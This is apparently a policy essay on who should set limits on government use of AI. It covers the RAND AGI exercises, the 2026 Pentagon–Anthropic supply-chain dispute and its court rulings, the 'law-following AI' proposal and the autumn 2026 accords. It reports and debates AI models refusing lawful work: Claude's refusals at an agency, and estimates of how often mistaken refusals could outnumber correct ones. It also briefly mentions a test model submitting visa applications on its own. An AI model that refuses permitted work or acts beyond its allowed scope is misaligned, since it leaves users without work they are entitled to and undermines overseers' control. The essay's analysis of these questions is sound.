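RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give some idea of how such advisers might reason. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present options, and the participants recommend what the president should do.

Predd and colleagues describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first receive intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company tells them it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

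Participants disagreed mainly about whether falling behind China or the technology itself was the greater danger. Those more worried about falling behind wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American work, while those more worried about the technology were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Many favoured investment and looser energy rules, and saw opportunities to give AI laboratories secret government data. Participants also had to judge technical claims from a company that wanted the government's help, and concluded that the government needed to get much better at checking such claims itself.

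Six discussions cannot show how often a real government would choose confrontation. The participants knew that nobody would die if they were wrong, and the exercise ended with advice that a president might ignore. It was also built around the president's advisers, so Congress and the courts would matter only if a participant thought of them. The four Robot Insurgency exercises have similar limits. Such exercises are more useful for discovering what officials would need to know but cannot find out. In Two Moonshots, for example, the participants had no quick way to learn whether AGI gives a lasting advantage to whoever gets it first.

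### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A company is an unusual kind of check because it can refuse a use before the government has the tool. The United States tested this check in 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

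In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new military platform and told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months but did not reach agreement.

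Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

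Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal decisions on 3 March, under two laws.

According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, while Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May. Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue. Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic could have cost it far more, because every company that worked for the Pentagon would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

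Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order on 26 March, and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond first. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied largely on the fear that Anthropic could access models already running on secret systems, a claim the government had since dropped. Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

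The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government and in April refused to pause the other designation. It called the harm to Anthropic "relatively contained", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and weighed it against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. When the court heard the full case in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a dissatisfied Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

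On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The Pentagon had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon argued that a refusal during a real operation could lead to deaths. The majority decided that the law covers even a supplier that means no harm, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

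The two courts interpreted some of the same evidence very differently. The refusals were apparently those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the agency was dissatisfied.

Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely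 because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors may have to stop using them in military work too, but Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic remains blocked.

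The Pentagon found other suppliers without waiting for the courts. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified networks. OpenAI also made a deal shortly after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two concerns, but the wording it published allowed all lawful purposes and ruled out independent AI control of autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon could therefore weaken that limit by relaxing its own policy.

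### Who should set the limits

The case for letting elected government set the limits is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. An executive who can forbid mass surveillance could also forbid something most voters want, such as help for an ally under attack. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticises Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, and Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

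The opposing argument is that the law lags behind what AI can do. Amodei argued this about surveillance in his January essay and in his emails to Michael. American agencies can already buy some location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could combine them into a file on almost every citizen. Amodei's concern about weapons was more technical. He thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and its developer may be in the best position to know that.

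The government's own lawyers are also the first to judge what counts as "lawful". If the use is secret, the people it affects may never find out and cannot challenge it. When a company insists on its own limits, someone outside the government can object, although in this case Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was respecting its limits.

Hegseth's complaint about a veto is weak as long as other suppliers are available. Anthropic's refusal meant that the Pentagon had to switch to other models, but it could still pursue both uses. For the same reason, the refusal gave Americans little protection. It would have protected them more if every leading company had insisted on the same conditions, or if Anthropic had been far ahead, but then a few executives really would have been limiting an elected government. Congress could resolve the problem by writing the two conditions into law, because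 the limits would then bind every supplier and be set by elected representatives.

Until it does, the dispute may affect how other companies behave. The 17 former officials warn that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. The government's conduct also casts some doubt on how dangerous it thought Anthropic was. Immediately after the designation, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with the company, and by August officials were discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work.

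### Systems that refuse illegal orders

A limit could also be built into the AI system, so that it would not depend on outside oversight. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

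Officials provide a check on government when they refuse orders, and automation would otherwise remove it. O'Keefe and his colleagues want to preserve this check by placing legal duties directly on AI agents. Earlier scholars imagined translating laws into code rule by rule, but this proposal relies on the ability of current models to read a statute and reason about it in ordinary language.

The main objection, which Hegseth made to Anthropic, is that developers would train the system to interpret the law, so they or the model could end up with a veto over the state. Lawyers often disagree about the law on war and surveillance, and the two courts in the Anthropic case disagreed about whether the government had violated the company's right to free speech. A system that always followed the president's lawyers would be a poor check on the president, but if it relied on its own reading of the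 law, an error in training could disable part of the government.

Mistaken refusals could outnumber correct ones. If one order in 10,000 is illegal, and the system wrongly refuses one lawful order in 1,000, it will wrongly refuse about ten lawful orders for every illegal order it could stop. An official in an office could do the refused task by hand and ask a court later, but soldiers in combat might die while they waited.

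The objection is much weaker if the system refuses only clear violations, such as shooting prisoners or detaining judges, and does so openly. American soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. The government could still give the task to a person, who could also refuse. Congress could require such systems by law, so that elected lawmakers set the limit. Developers would still have to make the refusals reliable, which they cannot yet do, as the discussion of sovereignty in model specifications showed.

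The D.C. Circuit's decision could make law-following AI systems harder to sell to the Pentagon. If a model's past refusals help justify calling its developer a supply-chain risk, developers have good reason to build models that do not refuse. A law-following system also would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses that the law allows.

### The arrangements of autumn 2026

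On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies volunteered to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check this monitoring, and accept outside audits. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, so the term now covers even ordinary software in official US documents.

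The administration and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of its board should also have met by the January deadline to review its compliance. The government made no comparable promises about the models it runs itself. If an auditor found that a company's model had entered a foreign network by accident, the auditor would report a failure, but the accord does not ask anyone to audit a government that sends the model there on purpose.

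The United States and China also announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology after a summit in September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel might help a government explain that an attack by its software was an accident. But neither government has announced as part of the dialogue that it will give up any use of AI. Their 2024 agreement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons went further in this respect, although outsiders cannot check whether they keep to it.

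The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, has a broader task. It adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group told companies that it would not tolerate late reports of such incidents, and commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. According to the White House, it did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting.

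Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to report break-ins and attempts to get around their safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. A later president could easily abolish the force.

So far, the autumn arrangements limit only companies, and only through voluntary promises. The force could still recommend limits on the government, because its report is supposed to cover civil liberties. But its members include Hegseth, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum that justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Michael is also in charge of building the system companies will use to report incidents to the government.
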